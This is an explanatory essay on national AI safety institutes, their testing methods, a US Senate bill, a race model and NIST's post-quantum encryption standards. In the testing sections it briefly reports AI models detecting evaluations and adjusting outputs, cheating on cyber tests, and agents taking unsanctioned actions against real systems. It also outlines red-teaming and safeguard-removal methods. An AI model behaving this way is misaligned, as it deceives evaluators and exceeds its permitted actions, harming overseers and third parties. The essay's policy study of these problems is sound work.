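# National AI safety institutes in the AI and quantum race: the case for them, how they are built, and how they work with foreign counterparts

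## What a national AI safety institute is and does

A national AI safety institute is a state-backed technical body that tests advanced AI models and advises its government on their risks. The United Kingdom and the United States announced the first two in November 2023. About a dozen governments now have one, though several of these institutes go by other names. They focus on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Companies in the United States and China build most of these models. The institutes typically run evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or how well its safeguards hold. An evaluation that an outside body runs before the developer releases the model is usually called pre-deployment testing. Supporters of the institutes argue that governments need tests of these models that do not rely on the developers' claims.

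Unlike a regulator, an institute usually cannot give orders. The UK's AI Safety Institute (UK AISI, renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025) stated in its *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024) that it is "not a regulator". It does not set out to declare any system "safe" and takes no responsibility for a company's decision to release a model. The exception is the EU AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models under the EU AI Act. It does much of an institute's work but, as Variengien and Martinet note in *AI Safety Institutes* (2024), it can also request information from developers and apply sanctions.

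Standards agencies bring firms and experts together to agree on common technical rules, and tend to be slow because they have to hear from everyone. AI safety institutes supply these agencies with tests and measurements. The two are less distinct in the United States, where the institute is a unit of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

The large developers have their own safety teams, but those teams work for companies that want to sell the models. "Companies can't be left to mark their own homework," says Rishi Sunak, the prime minister who created UK AISI, in *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a New York Times report from May 2026 published in The Indian Express. Private evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research are also separate from the developers, but they lack a state's authority and, usually, access to its secrets. Variengien and Martinet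 note that only authorised government bodies may run certain tests that touch on national security.

### Origin and first wave

*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (2024), a study by Araujo, Fort and Guest for the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, traces the model for these institutes to Britain. In April 2023 the British government announced a Foundation Model Taskforce, with an initial £100 million, to focus its work on the most advanced AI models. It renamed the team the Frontier AI Taskforce in September and turned it into the AI Safety Institute at its Bletchley Park summit in early November.

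In the declaration they signed at Bletchley, governments identified particular risks from deliberate misuse and loss of control of "frontier" AI, and named cybersecurity and biotechnology as areas of special concern. On the second day, some of them and the leading companies recognised the importance of jointly testing the next generation of models. This understanding did not become a legal duty. By May 2024, UK AISI had reported testing one frontier model before its release.

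The United States announced its institute in the same month as Britain, and Japan followed in February 2024. Araujo and colleagues call these three the first wave. They found that all three were technical bodies inside government, with a clear mandate for the safety of advanced AI and no regulatory powers. The three institutes had the same functions (research, standards and cooperation), and evaluations ran through each of them. The study also lists what the first wave avoided: responsibility for everything to do with AI, heavy bureaucracy, and the power to regulate. Among the criticisms it records is one that comes especially from American interest groups: that a focus on safety harms innovation and competitiveness, at a time of fierce competition with China. The study sorted the seven bodies of autumn 2024 like this:

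| Jurisdiction | Class in the study | Main work | Known funding in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | First wave | Evaluations, research, international coordination | £100 million until 2030 |
| United States | First wave | Evaluations, standards | $10 million for 2024/2025 |
| Japan | First wave | Evaluations, standards | Unclear |
| European Union | Same period, but distinct | Codes of practice, regulation, evaluations | €46.5 million to set up |
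| Singapore | Potentially similar | Research | $37 million to set up in 2022 |
| Canada | Potentially similar | Evaluations | C$50 million |
| France | Potentially a new trend | Research, innovation, evaluations | Unclear |

The list has since grown. South Korea opened an institute in November 2024, France formally established its institute in January 2025, and India and Australia announced theirs in January and November 2025. Most of these governments also belong to an international network of institutes, which they agreed to form in Seoul in May 2024.

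The study suggested that France might start a second wave of institutes that focus on innovation as well as safety. A similar shift then happened within the first wave. The American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025 and, in October 2026, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The British institute replaced "safety" in its name with "security". Of the traits the study found that the institutes shared, their lack of regulatory power has changed least.

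### A pre-deployment test, step by step

UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (October 2024) describes the institute's testing procedure, parts of which were still an aim at the time. The procedure shows what a test involves and how much of it is outside the institute's control.

UK AISI chooses which models to test by their likely danger, which it estimates from the computing power used to train them and how widely people will be able to use them. It then needs an access agreement, under which the developer voluntarily lets it test the model. A released chatbot refuses many dangerous requests, so a tester who sees only that version learns about the refusals but little about the knowledge the model would reveal without them. UK AISI therefore also asks for a "helpful only" version, which has not been trained to refuse. It also asks for the means to switch safeguards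 off, permission to fine-tune the model (train it further for a particular task), and regular talks with the company's own testers.

Developers have reasons to hesitate before giving an institute access to their models. RUSI (2026), a British defence and security think tank, held a series of workshops on the risks of each type of outside access to closed models. Another government may also hesitate. In September 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security Institute* (Kelly, 2026) relayed reports that both companies would keep new models from the British testers. The White House had reportedly asked them to wait for an American review. In October the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. According to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test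 latest AI models, minister says*, he added that a country "reliant on someone else's technology" has to be realistic about how permanent such access is.

The institute next chooses which risks to study. In 2024, UK AISI's list covered misuse (chemical, biological and cyber), effects on society such as the manipulation of beliefs, systems that act with little human oversight, and the strength of safeguards. For each risk, staff try to work out how a capability could lead to harm, such as how skill at a certain kind of coding could lead to an attack on critical infrastructure. They then look for the level of capability at which someone should act. This work requires sensitive knowledge about who might attack and how, and the institute works with Britain's security agencies on these threats.

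The staff then build the tasks. Question sets are quick to run. Domain experts write open-ended questions with a marking scheme, and a language model marks the answers after staff have calibrated it against human markers. Agent tasks give the model tools and a goal. For example, in the "capture the flag" format, the model must find an item hidden in a target computer system, which makes success easy to score. In expert red teaming, specialists work with the model and try to get dangerous help from it or break its safeguards. A human uplift study compares people who have the model with people who have only existing tools, such as internet search. Staff write the method, the scoring rules and a draft report before they receive the model, because the release date may leave little time afterwards.

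Safety institutes get much of their expertise from outside organisations. By February 2024 UK AISI had 22 partner organisations, including the security firm Trail of Bits, which divided a cyber-attack into separate tasks for the institute. Scale AI, a company with its own evaluation laboratory, announced that it would develop tests with the American institute.

When the model arrives, staff run automated tests first. These take a few days, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting. If the results suggest a worrying rise over earlier models, staff add manual probing and some red teaming, which takes another week or two. A large jump calls for full red teaming and perhaps an uplift study, which can take several weeks. In 2024, AISI still considered it an open question how far quick tests could replace slow ones. The scheme depends on the answer because if the first tests miss a worrying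 rise, staff won't run the later ones.

The hard part of testing is elicitation, or getting a model to perform at its best. Testers rewrite prompts, fine-tune the model, attach software tools and attack the safeguards, but a patient criminal might still get more out of it. A model's failure at a task is therefore weaker evidence of its abilities than a success. Frontier models also detect when they are under test, with an accuracy of up to 80%, and adjust their outputs, according to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026). UK AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. The tests can also cause harm. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) cites nineteen events in ten UK AISI test runs in which AI agents took unsanctioned action against real systems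 and people.

A score means little without a baseline, which may be the performance of human experts, novices or earlier models. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, for example, found that models completed apprentice-level cyber tasks 50% of the time on average, up from just over 10% in early 2024. Human baselines depend on recruiting suitable people, and on how long they get, whether they may go online and what incentive they have to try hard. Some early work had no human baseline. The study with Trail of Bits relied on expert judgement to conclude that models might help novices with a limited number of attack tasks, and had no comparison group of people working without a model.

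The institute then reports to the developer, which can fix the weaknesses the testers found, and to its own government, which gets early warning of what the models can do. Xander Davies, whose red team at UK AISI needed about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot, told the New York Times that companies try to fix the problems and report back. The institute's reports are not binding, and the British House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) observes that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee action when the public and the company's safety assessments differ.

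The last step is deciding what to publish. UK AISI keeps the details of its methods confidential so that nobody can prepare a model for the test, and it aims to release only a selection of results. Results often contain sensitive material, as AISI explained in November 2024, and can also contain company secrets. Publication can still be fast. Findings on Anthropic's Mythos model came out six days after the company announced it in April 2026. But the public cannot tell how many tests never took place. According to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, nobody is obliged to tell Parliament or the public when a company refuses access.

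### Where the designs differ

A government setting up an institute has to decide who hosts it, what its legal basis is, how much money and staff it gets, how it obtains models, what it must publish, and whether it can act on what it finds.

Britain put its institute directly in a ministry, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The American institute is in a standards agency under the Department of Commerce, the Japanese one is in an agency for promoting information technology, and Singapore's is in a university. Araujo and colleagues think that being part of government probably helped the first wave of institutes negotiate access with companies, which risk stricter rules later if they refuse. They think it may also have helped the institutes get sensitive information from other agencies. An institute at a university would presumably find it harder to get either.

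An institute's legal basis affects its stability. The EU AI Office works under a statute. Britain has no legislative framework for frontier AI, and *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* reports that UK AISI's mandate changed twice within 15 months.

Money and staff limit what an institute can test itself. The New York Times report said UK AISI had roughly 100 employees and £360 million of government money, while the American body had about $10 million that year. Institutes also compete with AI companies for the same engineers. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits UK AISI with attracting leading technical people at lower salaries than the private sector, but a small institute may not manage that. Japan planned in 2024 to do no research and development of its own and to draw on partner institutes' evaluations. Araujo and colleagues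 expected diminishing returns if every new institute ran the same general tests, and suggested that each specialise in something its country is good at, such as semiconductors for Japan.

The developer and the institute have most of the discretion over access and publication. Cavanaugh and Camilleri stress that UK AISI cannot compel a company to share a model, whereas the EU AI Office has legal guarantees of access. A voluntary agreement does not by itself settle whether testers may look inside the model (white-box access) or only send it prompts and read the answers (black-box access).

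The sharpest disagreement is over whether an institute should have regulatory powers. Araujo and colleagues argue that an institute without them stays small, quick and out of political fights, and that companies find it easier to work with. They concede that closeness to industry could compromise its independence. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) raises the same concern and adds that such closeness reduces the appetite for tougher enforcement. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee lists ten gaps in Britain's framework, including the lack of statutory powers over model access and of any power to restrict or halt deployment. UK AISI has not asked for a regulatory role. Its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says the institute does not seek to mandate requirements and instead offers its expertise for future standards.

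Schwab and colleagues surveyed twenty jurisdictions that host no frontier developer and found that almost every evaluation body in them, like Britain's institute, lacks the power to act on its findings. Outside the EU, none of the twenty imposes a binding evaluation requirement on model developers.

The case for relying on goodwill depends largely on whether developers would share less under compulsion than they now share voluntarily, and there is little evidence either way. If companies cooperate partly because they fear stricter rules, their cooperation is only as reliable as that threat is credible, and most of these governments are dealing with foreign companies that they can neither license nor tax.

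## The race argument and the US bill that rests on it

The American institute exists by a decision of the Department of Commerce, and a later decision could undo it. Since 2024, senators from both parties have tried to make it permanent through the Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act, which they defend mainly by pointing to foreign competition. The race argument is the claim that such competition is a reason to have a national safety institute that works with foreign counterparts. The bill's lead sponsor, the Indiana Republican Todd Young, promised American leadership in the "global race" for AI and other emerging technologies in *Young, Cantwell Reintroduce Future of AI Innovation Act* (2026), published by his office. Global Relay's *Senate bill on AI seeks private sector participation in federal innovation* described the 2024 version in similar terms and counted quantum computing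 among those technologies.

### What the bill would do

The senators introduced the bill in April 2024 and reintroduced it on 26 February 2026. In between, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The first version is the *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2024* (2024), held in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws and proposals. The second is the U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026).

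Under the 2026 text, NIST would have 90 days to set up the centre, whose mission is to help companies and federal agencies develop voluntary best practices for assessing AI systems. Some of its seventeen functions are usual for a safety institute, such as supporting red teaming, working on methods for measuring AI systems, and researching safeguards against the use of AI for chemical, biological or nuclear threats. Others have little to do with testing, such as listing occupations in which workers need AI training. The centre would assess systems using information that is public or that companies volunteer, and NIST would get no new enforcement powers.

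The standards would be voluntary too. NIST would support technical standards for testing the parts of an AI system, from training data and cloud infrastructure to the finished model. It would consult a consortium of companies, researchers and civil society groups at least once a quarter.

Some of the testing would happen in testbeds, which are physical or virtual facilities for rigorous, repeatable tests. The Departments of Commerce and Energy would have a year to start a testbed programme with the national laboratories, some of which can do classified work. The departments would give priority to security weaknesses, including AI systems that can carry out cyber-attacks on their own. Companies could volunteer their models for testing, along with software agents and robots that run on those models. The programme would end after seven years.

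Quantum computing features less in the bill than in the publicity for it. A section on materials science allows the two departments to use the testbed programme to combine AI with "quantum hybrid computing and robotics", and the suggested topics for prize competitions also include quantum computing. Both provisions aim to speed up research. The bill does not task the centre with testing quantum technology for dangers, and NIST's work on quantum-safe encryption began long before the bill.

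The White House science office and several agencies could run the prize competitions, which the bill calls grand challenges. The suggested topics include microchips, methods for controlling AI, and detecting fentanyl at the border. Only US companies, citizens and permanent residents could win, and all the research would have to take place in the United States.

The last large part is a coalition with "like-minded" governments. It would support common standards and joint research, and its members would need strong protection of intellectual property and export controls. The coalition changed more than most of the bill between the two versions:

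| Part of the bill | 2024 text | 2026 text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the body | AI Safety Institute | Center for AI Standards and Innovation |
| Aim of its guidelines | "Safe" development and use of AI | "Secure" development and use of AI |
| Data on AI incidents | Share with partners and allies | No such function |
| Materials testbed with quantum and robotics | Required | Optional, within the general testbed programme |
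| Prize competitions | At least three, within a year of the list of topics | Optional |
| Purpose of the coalition | Common standards, including safety standards | Also to promote US standards and counter adversaries' influence |
| China | No clause | Excluded until US trade officials find that it keeps its World Trade Organization commitments |
| Companies' confidential material | No duty to disclose it | Also closed to everyone except the company and the testers |

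The change in the last row could greatly affect work with foreign institutes. A company decides what counts as confidential. The centre may share only aggregated information with identifying details removed, and the bill lists the recipients as companies, the public and other US agencies. The British institute could still compare methods with the centre, but it would presumably have to get a developer's confidential material from the developer.

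### Where the bill stands

The 2024 version of the bill got further in Congress than the current one has. The Senate Commerce Committee approved it by voice vote that year, according to MeriTalk, a news outlet on government technology. Its supporters then hoped to attach it to a bill that Congress had to pass. Axios' *Senators revive bipartisan AI innovation bill* reports that it was left out of the annual defence bill because a few Republican senators, including Ted Cruz, resisted. The AI bill lapsed when that Congress ended.

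Cruz now chairs the committee that has to consider the new version. The committee has had the bill since February, and there is no sign of a vote. PolicyRisk's bill tracker entry, *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), still lists it as "Introduced". The latest step in The Lobby News' tracker entry, *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), is a "star print", a corrected reprint of the text. If Congress does not pass the bill before its term ends in January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

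A separate House bill to make the centre permanent has advanced further. On 25 June 2026 the House Science Committee voted unanimously for the bill, by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, which would write the centre into law as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that it would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, whereas Congress appropriated up to $10 million for 2026. Obernolte called the $20 million "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew the right figure. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that by 17 September none of the AI bills the committee had cleared over the summer had reached the House floor. Obernolte hoped to combine them for a vote in December.

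The Senate bill authorises no money for the centre. It also requires NIST to reimburse the national laboratories for the computers and staff it uses, unless the government waives the charge. The Software & Information Industry Association, a trade group that supports the bill, complains in *Future of AI Innovation* (2026), from Senator Todd Young's office, that NIST lacks resources. If passed, the bill would make the centre harder to abolish but could leave it with too little money to test much.

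### The argument in steps

The 2026 text contains very little of the reasoning behind it. It has no findings section, and its one general statement is that AI policy should maximise the technology's potential to benefit everyone with a stake in it. The sponsors talk about leadership, growth and national security. This explains why they want more research, but not why a country that wants to win a race should pay for a testing body, let alone share the work with foreigners. A version of the argument that does explain it looks like this:

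1. Countries and companies compete to lead in AI and quantum technology.
2. Competition leads developers to cut safety testing short.
3. A government cannot judge how dangerous a model is, or how far its rivals have got, without its own testers.
4. Testers in one country see only part of the problem.
5. So a government should have a national institute, and the institute should cooperate with foreign counterparts.

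Premise 3 is the main reason for an institute, and its claim about danger does not depend on a race. If a company with no competitors built a dangerous model, its government would still need someone who could test it. Premises 1 and 2 add urgency and are also a reason for someone other than the developer to check the model, though a law that made developers pay for outside tests might also provide that check.

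Premise 4 supports only cooperation. A government could accept it and just read other countries' results, much as Japan planned in 2024 to draw on the evaluations of partner institutes. Premise 1 counts against cooperation, because a country risks more by sharing when competition is fiercer. The argument must therefore also assume either that the partners are not the rivals or that some findings are safe to share even with rivals. The bill relies on the first assumption, as its coalition of friendly governments leaves out China.

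Few people dispute that countries compete, but premise 2 is supported more by opinion than by measurement. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, welcomed the 2024 bill in *Future of AI Innovation Act Improves Responsible AI Innovation in Federal Government* and argued that government has to shape incentives so that companies avoid "the rush to market". That worry is plausible, but it is not a measure of how many days of testing have been lost to competition.

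The evidence for premise 3 is stronger for a country's own companies than for foreign rivals. Fist, Khan and colleagues write in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* that much of the best information about AI progress stays inside the companies, which don't have to disclose most of it. But their first remedy is for companies to publish more, which would help governments even without an institute. An institute can test a Chinese model once its developer releases it, but not while the model is still in the laboratory. Spies are more likely than an institute to learn about unreleased models.

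Premise 4 is strongest for countries that have no frontier developer and weakest for the United States, where companies build many of the most capable models. Even so, American testers might learn from foreign experts and from incidents abroad. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes that the network of national institutes grow into an international agency, modelled on the one for nuclear energy, that would monitor whether countries keep to common safeguards. Members would get access to advanced chips as an incentive to join. This plan would require much more than a coalition on standards, and Belfield thinks building such institutions could take decades.

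### A model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, worked out mathematically how competition could lead developers to neglect safety. They imagine several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. The model has five variables:

- n is the number of teams.
- c is a team's capability. Chance assigns each team a value between 0 and µ, and every value is equally likely.
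- µ is the highest possible capability. If µ is large, skill decides the race. If it is small, a team can gain a lot by skimping on safety.
- s is the level of safety a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). If the team wins, it succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.
- e is the enmity between teams. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e. With e = 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

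Each team's score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins, so adding safety slows a team down. The paper compares the Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing only its own level of safety, across three situations that differ in what the teams know.

Suppose that e = 1 and µ = 2, and that team A has a capability of 1.5 and team B has 1.2.

If neither team knows any capabilities, including its own, both choose s = µ/(en) = 2/(1 × 2) = 1, which is complete safety. If one team lowered its safety by one percentage point, its chance of winning would rise by half a point. But it would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases the cut adds a full point of risk, which averages to half a point across all cases. The gain only matches the loss, so the team has no reason to cut safety. Since both teams choose complete safety, A wins and there is no risk of disaster.

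If each team knows only its own capability, it chooses s = c/(en − e + 1), which here is half its capability. A chooses 0.75 and B chooses 0.6. A wins by 0.75 to 0.6, with a 25% chance of disaster.

If both know everything, the leader sets its safety level at the capability gap between them divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. The gap is 0.3, so A lowers its safety to 0.3 and scores 1.2. B could match this only by giving up every precaution, which is not worth it to B. A wins, but with a 70% chance of disaster. If B's capability had been only 0.4, A could have kept complete safety and scored 0.5, which B could not have matched.

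These are the risks for one pair of teams. For the overall risk, one has to average over all the capabilities the teams might have had. With private knowledge it is (en − e + 1)ⁿ / ((n + 1)µⁿ) = 4/12, or 33%. With public knowledge it is 1 − µ/(e(n + 1)) + (µ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/(e(n + 1)µⁿ) = 1 − 2/3 + 1/12, or 42%. The same method, with the versions of the formulas that apply at low µ, gives the other rows of this table:

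| Two teams | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| µ = 2, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| µ = 2, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| µ = 0.5, e = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

In this model, more information can make a disaster more likely. A team that knows nothing acts on the average case, in which cutting corners may not be worth the risk. A leader that learns a rival is close behind has a reason to cut them. In the first row, this happens in three out of four races, and the greater safety of races with a wide gap does not make up for it. In the bottom row, however, where skill matters little and enmity is moderate, a race is safer when the teams know everything than when they know only about themselves, though in every row it is safest when they know nothing.

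This is a problem for premise 3, which treats knowledge of an AI system's dangers and knowledge of rivals' progress as equally good reasons for an institute. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, knowing who is ahead and by how much raises the risk, and an institute that publishes capability scores gives developers that information. But the model also assumes that teams know exactly how much risk each cut in safety brings, which real developers do not. It therefore leaves out the benefit of an institute that finds a weakness before release and helps to fix it.

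*Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a later paper, also qualifies the result. In its model, rivals who learn each other's capabilities may find that they are far apart and compete less, or that they are close and race harder. A race also tends to be more dangerous when a small lead greatly increases the chance of winning. Armstrong and colleagues assume an extreme case, in which the smallest lead in score wins outright. Their model may exaggerate the pressure on real companies, which can come second and still make good profits.

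The models suggest that an institute should be careful about publishing rankings and that lower enmity helps, though neither model measures actual companies. Armstrong and colleagues propose reducing enmity by building trust, sharing technology and merging projects. They add that secrecy can get in the way of that trust, even though it might otherwise seem the safest policy. The language of the bill's sponsors might also get in the way. EA Forum's encyclopedia-style entry *ai race* notes that leaders who describe AI as a winner-takes-all contest may make cooperation harder and conflict worse.

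### Objections and replies

Some opponents of testing fear that it slows the leader while its rivals carry on. The Senate bill would cause little delay by itself, since companies could refuse a test or release a model before the results came in. Even a thorough institute could finish quickly if its first automated tests found nothing worrying. The objection is stronger if tests become compulsory and the race is close. In the model of the race, a leader can take full safety precautions and stay ahead only if its lead is large enough. Fist and colleagues want the United States to extend its lead over China partly to gain time to manage the risks. On that view, testing is one use for the lead, which would do little for safety if the government never gave up any of it for that purpose.

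Another worry is that the institute will become an instrument of industrial policy, and much of the 2026 text supports that worry. The coalition would promote American standards abroad, and the prizes must benefit American industry. Axios interprets the 2025 name change as a shift from safety to rapid growth. A testing body that is also supposed to help its country's companies has a reason to go easy on them, which gives foreign partners a reason to doubt its findings. Defenders can reply that companies are more willing to open up to an agency that is useful to them, and that other agencies would run most of the prizes. I find this only half convincing, because the bill has no rule to protect unwelcome findings and does not require the centre to publish its results on any particular model.

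Private evaluators might be able to do the work instead. The bill itself is meant to encourage an industry of third-party testers, and the FRONTIER Act, a House bill on the most capable models, would make developers submit to review by independent verification organisations, as Saxena reports. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, used his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* to commit his company to embedding outside evaluators, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Evaluators inside a company could see much more than an institute that gets a finished model shortly before its release. For example, they might notice a problem during training.

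But a company's pledge is not legally binding, so the company can withdraw the access it gives evaluators. Private testers also usually lack access to state secrets, and they can make serious mistakes. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked three companies during cybersecurity tests. A "misunderstanding" with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet, according to *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Governments are not necessarily better at testing, since AI agents have also taken unsanctioned action against real systems in UK AISI's tests. The better reason for a public institute is that governments need people who can tell a good private evaluation from a bad one. That might take a smaller institute than one that runs every test itself.

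The objection that voluntary testing changes nothing is harder to answer. If competition leads companies to cut testing short, the company under the most pressure has the most reason to turn testers away. Premise 2 therefore counts against the bill's voluntary design, even though the bill rests on it. Supporters can reply that some companies do fix what testers find, as the head of UK AISI's red team says they try to do. A government that learns of a danger early can also prepare its own defences, whatever the company decides. But outsiders can't easily tell how often a finding has changed or delayed a release.

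Maria Cantwell, the Washington Democrat who sponsors the bill with Young, now wants more than voluntary tests. On 7 October 2026 she proposed continuous testing by government and independent experts, and audits to check that developers meet federal safeguards before releasing certain models. Developers would have to give the testers the access they need. MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI* reports that her plan also includes common safety standards with allies and an emergency channel to China. Her plan would answer the objection much better than her bill does, but it would give up the arrangement that made the institute easy for companies to accept.

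Finally, shared findings might help rivals. A detailed account of how a model breaks into a computer system could teach an attacker, and a description of a new training method could help a competitor catch up. Fist and colleagues argue, about company disclosures in general, that the leading firms in the United States and China probably already know most of the industry's technical measures, so publishing them would give rivals little advantage. They make an exception for recent breakthroughs that foreign companies lack. Institutes could make a similar distinction, sharing general methods and weaknesses widely but keeping exact test questions, attack instructions and unreleased models' scores to themselves or a few trusted partners.

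## Quantum technology: how NIST made encryption standards with foreign researchers

Governments fear that a large quantum computer could break much of the encryption that protects the internet. NIST, which also houses the American AI testers, spent nearly eight years on the first standards to replace it. It published the candidate algorithms and let anyone try to break them, and researchers in China took part.

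### How a quantum computer would break encryption

Public-key encryption lets two people who have never met exchange secrets online. The recipient publishes one key, which anyone can use to lock a message, and keeps a private key that unlocks it. The scheme is safe only if nobody can work out the private key from the public one. In RSA, a widely used scheme, the public key contains a number N made by multiplying two large primes. Anyone who finds the primes can work out the private key. For an N of about 600 digits, no known method lets an ordinary computer find the primes in a useful time.

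In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor found a much faster way for quantum computers to factor a large number, N, by finding the length of a repeating pattern. For N = 15, dividing the powers of 2 by 15 leaves the remainders 2, 4, 8, 1, then 2, 4, 8, 1 again, so the pattern repeats every four steps. Raising 2 to half that length gives 2² = 4, and the numbers on either side of 4 are 3 and 5, the prime factors of 15. With a larger N, these neighbours usually only share a factor with N, which is easy to extract, and sometimes one has to start again with a number other than 2. An ordinary computer can do every step quickly except finding the length of the pattern, which may be astronomically large. A quantum computer can find it by holding many powers in one combined state and making the wrong lengths mostly cancel out. A related method breaks elliptic-curve encryption, the other common type.

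Machines that can do this are still years away, according to SC Media's *Trump signs executive order to accelerate US quantum computing strategy*. But a spy can copy encrypted data now and read it once such a machine exists. In the cryptographer Michele Mosca's formula, x is the number of years the data must stay secret, y is the number of years it takes to replace the encryption, and z is the number of years until the machine arrives. If x + y is greater than z, some data is at risk. For example, suppose a ministry takes five years to replace its encryption, and its files must stay secret for ten years. Files encrypted just before the switch must stay secret until year fifteen. If the machine arrives in year twelve, a spy who copied those files can read them three years too early.

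The White House's *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks*, a June 2026 executive order, gives this danger as a reason to hurry. Federal agencies must use quantum-safe methods for key exchange in their most important systems by the end of 2030, and for digital signatures by the end of 2031. The previous deadline was 2035, according to CyberScoop's *Trump executive orders speed up post-quantum migration, boost industry*. Key exchange probably comes first because a spy can store encrypted messages now and decrypt them later, while nobody can forge a signature until a powerful enough quantum computer exists.

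The threat is a good reason for a government to have experts who can judge new encryption. Competition makes their work more urgent, since a rival might build the machine first. But the defence is the same whoever builds it, and a country can adopt it without leading in quantum computing.

### The competition

The replacements need different mathematics because they have to resist both ordinary and quantum computers, as NIST explained in 2019. The most successful type uses equations with small errors. Equations such as 3x + 5y = 19 and 2x + 7y = 20 are easy to solve (x is 3 and y is 2). But nobody knows an efficient way to solve them, even with a quantum computer, when there are hundreds of unknowns, each total is slightly wrong, and totals wrap around like the hours on a clock. Cryptographers call these schemes lattice-based, after the grids of points that describe the problem geometrically.

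NIST could not prove that any such scheme was safe, so it asked the world's cryptographers to propose schemes and try to break each other's. NIST's timeline dates the formal call to 20 December 2016. NIST put the proposals online with a link for official comments, as its *Round 1 Submissions* page shows, and promised to post all relevant comments in full. The field narrowed like this:

| Date | Step | Schemes |
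|---|---|---|
| December 2017 | First round | 69 |
| January 2019 | Second round | 26 |
| July 2020 | Third round | 15 |
| July 2022 | First choices | 4 chosen, 4 kept for more study |
| August 2024 | First standards | 3 |

Near the end of NIST's selection process, researchers in Europe broke two schemes that had survived for years, using only ordinary computers. In February 2022 Ward Beullens, a researcher at IBM in Zurich, published an attack on Rainbow, a signature scheme among the finalists. For one set of parameters, the attack recovered the secret key in a weekend on a laptop. That July, NIST kept a key-exchange scheme called SIKE for further study. Within weeks Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru, mathematicians at KU Leuven in Belgium, used a theorem from 1997 to break its smallest version in about an hour on a single processor core.

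These failures are good evidence for open testing, since the attackers worked outside both NIST and the United States. They also show that surviving a few years of attacks is weak evidence that a scheme is secure. NIST therefore chose schemes that rely on different kinds of mathematics. NIST (2024) released three standards that August. ML-KEM, which sets up shared keys, and ML-DSA, which produces digital signatures, are both based on lattices. The third, SLH-DSA, produces signatures using hash functions, which turn data into short fingerprints, so it should remain secure if the lattice schemes are broken. In March 2025 NIST also picked HQC, which uses error-correcting codes, as a backup for ML-KEM.

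NIST had meanwhile asked for more signature schemes in 2022. It received 50 proposals from 262 people in 28 countries, including China, according to slides in the PKI Consortium's *Update on the NIST standardization of additional signature schemes* (2025). The 2017 proposals had come from 278 people. NIST let 40 of the new schemes into the first round and 14 into the second. In 2026, after 18 months of evaluation, it announced the nine third-round schemes in *Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures*.

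Foreign researchers could propose encryption schemes and try to break them, but they had no vote on which ones became standards. NIST, an American agency, cooperated with individual researchers, and this did not require other governments to set up bodies of their own.

### China's standards

Researchers at Chinese institutions contributed to NIST's work. Yuchen Wang's *PQC in China and the development of PQC in Tongsuo* credits Jintai Ding of Xi'an Jiaotong-Liverpool University as a co-inventor of ML-KEM. Ding also helped invent Rainbow and two of the nine signature schemes still under review, SNOVA and UOV. LAC, a scheme from a team mostly at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, reached NIST's second round.

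China still wants its own standards. In February 2025 its Institute of Commercial Cryptography Standards invited proposals from around the world for public-key schemes and hash functions. Guilin Wang (2025) posted the announcement on NIST's discussion forum. The submission window runs from October 2025 to June 2026, with only updates allowed in the last two months, according to *Introduction to the Next-generation Commercial Cryptographic Algorithms Program*, the institute's slides for the Internet Engineering Task Force, an international body for internet standards.

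China then published 119 proposals and invited researchers everywhere to test them, according to *Κρυπτογράφηση*, a Greek news report from Madata.gr. The report dates this to September 2025, but submissions had not opened by then, so the correct year is presumably 2026. In early December 2026, the security company Hillstone Networks said that China had not yet formally released its own standards, according to *Chinese cybersecurity stocks surge amid growing fears about data security*, a Reuters story in The Standard.

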